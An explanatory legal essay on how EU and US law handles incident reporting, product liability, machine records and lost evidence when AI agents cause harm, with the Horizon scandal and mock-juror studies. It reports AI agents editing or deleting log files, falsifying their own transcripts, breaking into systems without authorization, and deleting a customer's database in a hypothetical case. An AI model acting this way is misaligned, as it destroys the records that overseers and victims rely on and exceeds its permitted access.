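Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It normally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The postponement delayed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

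Article 73 leaves the first judgment about causation to the provider, so a provider that wrongly believes its system was not involved will conclude it has nothing to report. The US crash-reporting order avoids this problem with its 30-second window, which applies regardless of what the manufacturer thinks caused the crash.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence that re-runs and hashes of the weights depend on, although the provider does not need permission to make the change. The rule would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never put that model on the market.

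Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. OpenAI probably filed its report about the German wiki under this requirement. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### When the manufacturer has to disprove involvement

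Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a company may have to prove that its product did not cause the damage. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not careless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that no US jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI products.

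The claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can limit the disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Under the directive, courts must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them.

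| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence it was required to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
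| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a woman installs an AI assistant on her laptop, and her family photos disappear from her cloud account. The cloud provider's log shows that the delete request came from the laptop while the assistant was running. This probably makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the assistant's manufacturer to disclose its records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

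She still has to connect the assistant with the deletion. She can argue that she can't reasonably be expected to reconstruct what a language model did on her laptop, and that the log makes the assistant the likely cause. If the court agrees, the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A record of every command the assistant sent that day might be enough. A statement that engineers searched the transcripts and found nothing probably wouldn't be, unless the manufacturer could also show that the search would have found a deletion command if the assistant had sent one.

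A manufacturer can only disclose evidence it has, so one that never kept logs might seem to benefit. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by treating a product that lacks a legally required means of logging as breaking a mandatory safety rule. But many AI products will have no such requirement until the AI Act's logging duties begin. Where no law requires logs, the claimant has to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

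An operator that keeps logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum may also have deleted them before a claim is filed. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

The directive would not help the customer in the 14:05 case. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. A business has to rely on its contract with the firm or on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

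### Machine records in US courts

US federal courts set a low bar for letting a jury see a record. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For a computer record, the party can meet this standard by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system produces accurate results.

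Since December 2017, a qualified person has usually been able to authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of testifying in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, such as the cloud host's access log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the qualified person normally checks by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

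In the 14:05 case, the firm's own engineer could sign the certificate for the agent's transcripts. A matching hash would show only that the copy in court is identical to the file the engineer copied. Someone could have altered that file earlier, and the firm could have left other files out. The customer could make all these points to the jury, which does not have to believe a record just because a certificate makes it admissible.

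Since 2014, the federal version of the rule on missing records has also required the opposing party, here the customer, to show that the records are untrustworthy, so the customer has to find a weakness in a logging system it has never seen.

The customer's best option may be to get records from others. In a federal lawsuit, the customer can require the firm to produce relevant documents and can subpoena the cloud host and the model's developer, whose records the firm could not have edited. But the customer first has to know enough to file a plausible complaint.

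A committee of the federal judiciary has proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert opinion had a person given it, the judge would apply the standard for expert testimony. The party offering the output would need to show that it is based on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

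Rule 707 would probably not affect a plain log entry, which records an event without interpreting it. It could apply if the firm offered as evidence the results of an AI model's search of its transcripts, because deciding whether a long transcript shows an intrusion takes expertise. The firm might then have to show how often the model misses intrusions. The US Department of Justice's representative voted against publishing the proposal. The public comment period closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual procedure it could not take effect before December 2027.

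### When the data are gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic data. A court can act only if all of the following are true:

- The party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
- It lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore the data or get them from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing log. The judge can impose the most severe penalties only after finding that the party intended to keep the other side from using the data in the lawsuit. The judge can then presume that the data were unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party outright.

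The timing of the complaint therefore matters. If the firm's software deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts, as OpenClaw does, and the customer first complains two days after the deletion, the firm will probably face no penalty. If the customer threatens to sue before the deletion and the firm lets it run anyway, the judge can take steps to repair the harm. To get more than that, the customer would have to show that the firm acted with intent. Some courts used to let juries assume that negligently lost records would have hurt the party that lost them, but a 2015 amendment ended this for electronic data in federal civil cases.

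The rule also doesn't specify what should happen if an AI agent deletes the log. OpenAI's agents often edited or deleted log files in their containers. In such a case, the firm could argue that it didn't intend to hide anything, and the customer could reply that the firm chose to give the agent access to the log. The outcome might depend largely on whether the firm already knew that its agent edited or deleted logs.

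The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* were able to recover data Tesla had lost because they had another source, the car's computer, but victims of an AI agent often won't have a second source.

### Subpoenas after the summer of 2026

Regulators can demand a broad range of records without first filing a lawsuit. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued by the Alabama Attorney General's Office on August 20, ordered OpenAI to produce all documents relating to the Hugging Face attack and the testing that led to it. It also asked about any other incident, with no limit on dates, in which an OpenAI model or agent had entered a system without authorization. OpenAI had until September 14 to respond.

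Several of the instructions address the weaknesses of an operator's records:

- OpenAI must preserve anything that may be relevant and report any loss immediately.
- For each relevant document that no longer exists, it must say who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- It must hand over earlier versions of documents as well as current ones.
- If it has nothing that answers a request, it must say so.
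- If it finds more material later, it should add that to its answer.

Whoever supervised the response must also swear in an affidavit that OpenAI made a "diligent, complete, and comprehensive search", that the documents are authentic, and that nobody has concealed, falsified or altered anything. The affidavit must list people who could testify to this.

The affidavit requires a sworn claim of completeness, which no log can supply. A knowingly false oath can be a crime, so the signer has a strong personal reason to search properly. But the signer swears to completeness only "to the best of my knowledge and belief", so an honest signer can be wrong. For example, an Anthropic employee could sincerely have sworn in July 2026 that the company's first scan had found all its incidents.

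The subpoena also requires a hash for each document, computed when OpenAI processes the files for delivery. The hash would reveal changes made after that point, but not changes made in July. The subpoena specifies MD5, and researchers have known since 2004 how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 can still catch accidental changes, but an operator could defeat it by preparing two such files in advance.

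California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also used a subpoena in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office announced it at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and the state sued OpenAI on November 16. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

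Part of California's complaint against OpenAI is about records. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described only some of the incidents and only in general terms.

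If this is accurate, the state can check whether OpenAI's documents are complete by comparing them with OpenAI's own count of 80. Investigators usually can't tell how many records are missing. The count is only a minimum, because it leaves out incidents that OpenAI never noticed.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and seeks remedies including civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state says in its complaint that "far more is required" from a company whose products have such broad abilities (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

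These are one side's allegations. In a reply Smalley quotes from CNBC, OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports OpenAI's argument that the case targets a problem every major AI lab faces. Both reports disclose real information, but OpenAI controlled the scope and redactions of the independent one, so it is a poor substitute for the records the state wants to examine.

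The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has begun a wider inquiry. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more detail from Curi's unnamed source. The FTC reportedly sent the demands on October 14. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

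In a consumer protection case, an agency has reason to demand marketing materials along with incident records, because it can then compare what the company told the public with what its records show. It could also check a public statement that an AI system was not involved in an incident against those records. Federal law requires companies that answer such a demand to certify under oath that they have produced everything it covers.

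On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony can reveal facts that a company never wrote down, such as which test environments its staff wrongly believed had no internet access. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

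### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts accept an operator's records without examining them. From 1999, the Post Office gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, built by the company that became Fujitsu's UK business. Independent subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts generally made them cover losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make it up, and often prosecuted them.

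The Post Office was in effect claiming non-involvement. It said its system had not caused the shortfalls, so the subpostmasters must have. In the 14:05 case, the firm could similarly argue that its agent did not delete the database, so somebody on the customer's staff did.

English law made it easier to rely on computer records by repealing section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the repeal because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought it did little to catch the errors that mattered. After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

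A subpostmaster could challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. In 2010 a court sentenced Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison over a shortfall of about £74,000. Shortly before her trial, Post Office staff had learned of a bug that produced discrepancies at dozens of branches, but nobody told the defense.

The Post Office also said for years that neither it nor Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts remotely. If that had been true, only people at the branch could have entered a false transaction. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, publicly contradicted the claim in 2015. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster knowing, and that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls.

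Better protection of the logs would not have solved this. Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions with digital seals that could reveal later changes. But if a bug or an engineer had created a false transaction, the archive preserved it with its seal intact, just like the real ones.

More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, most of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

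The presumption remained in force after the convictions were quashed, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it in criminal cases. Many critics want the party relying on a computer system to have to show that it was reliable, for example by disclosing known bugs, audits and records of who could change the data. The ministry was concerned about slowing down routine cases, and suggested exempting simpler evidence, such as text messages and breathalyzer readings, from any change.

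The case for reform is stronger for an AI agent's logs than for Horizon's accounts. Horizon was meant to produce the same result every time, so an expert could in principle find a bug and reproduce it. An agent may behave differently in each run, and some agents have falsified their own transcripts.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

In many US cases a jury also divides fault between the parties by percentage. The jury can't assign any to the AI system, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given to the AI.

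In one study, 199 US participants recruited online each received two of four short stories about harm involving generative AI. They split the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks for both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once, though the rate varied a lot between stories.

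| Story | Did the deployer contribute to the harm, as written? | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | Yes | 39.6% |
| Data loss | Yes | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | No | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | No | 9.5% |

In the last two rows, some participants blamed the AI even though its deployer had contributed nothing. These results don't establish that a jury would hold an operator's system responsible regardless of the records, because the AI had a part in the stories even when the deployer did not. In the fake kidnapping, for example, somebody used AI to clone a woman's voice. The stories also differed in other ways, so the deployer's role may not explain the whole gap between the rates.

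The researchers then told participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had first assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how each of them reassigned the AI's 15%. The last two columns assume that damages are $100,000, that the victim's compensation is reduced in proportion to their own fault, and that each defendant pays only for their own share.

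| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim can recover | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant A moved all the AI's blame to the deployer. Participant B increased everybody's share roughly in proportion. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and put more blame on the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved at least some of the blame to the victim or user, not counting changes small enough to be rounding. In 26 of 95 (27%), the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional increase would have given them.

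Blaming the AI can therefore help its operator. In the data-loss story, which resembles the 14:05 case, one participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data and put no separate blame on the company "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A firm whose agent deleted a database might prefer jurors who think this way to jurors who see the agent as the firm's tool.

In the last stage, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect payments, including rules under which a small change in fault can eliminate the victim's compensation. Participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross such a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover their full entitlement from any company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, so that shifts in blame between defendants would matter less.

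Other experiments suggest that the instructions an AI received make a large difference to how people judge its causal role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. Fifty participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, and they rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82.

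The firm in the 14:05 case would therefore probably persuade few jurors to blame the customer for the agent's deletion if the ticket asked only for help with slow queries, but it might persuade many more if the ticket said "drop the old tables". However, participants in both studies read an agreed account of what had happened, so they did not have to decide from disputed logs whether the AI had done anything at all.
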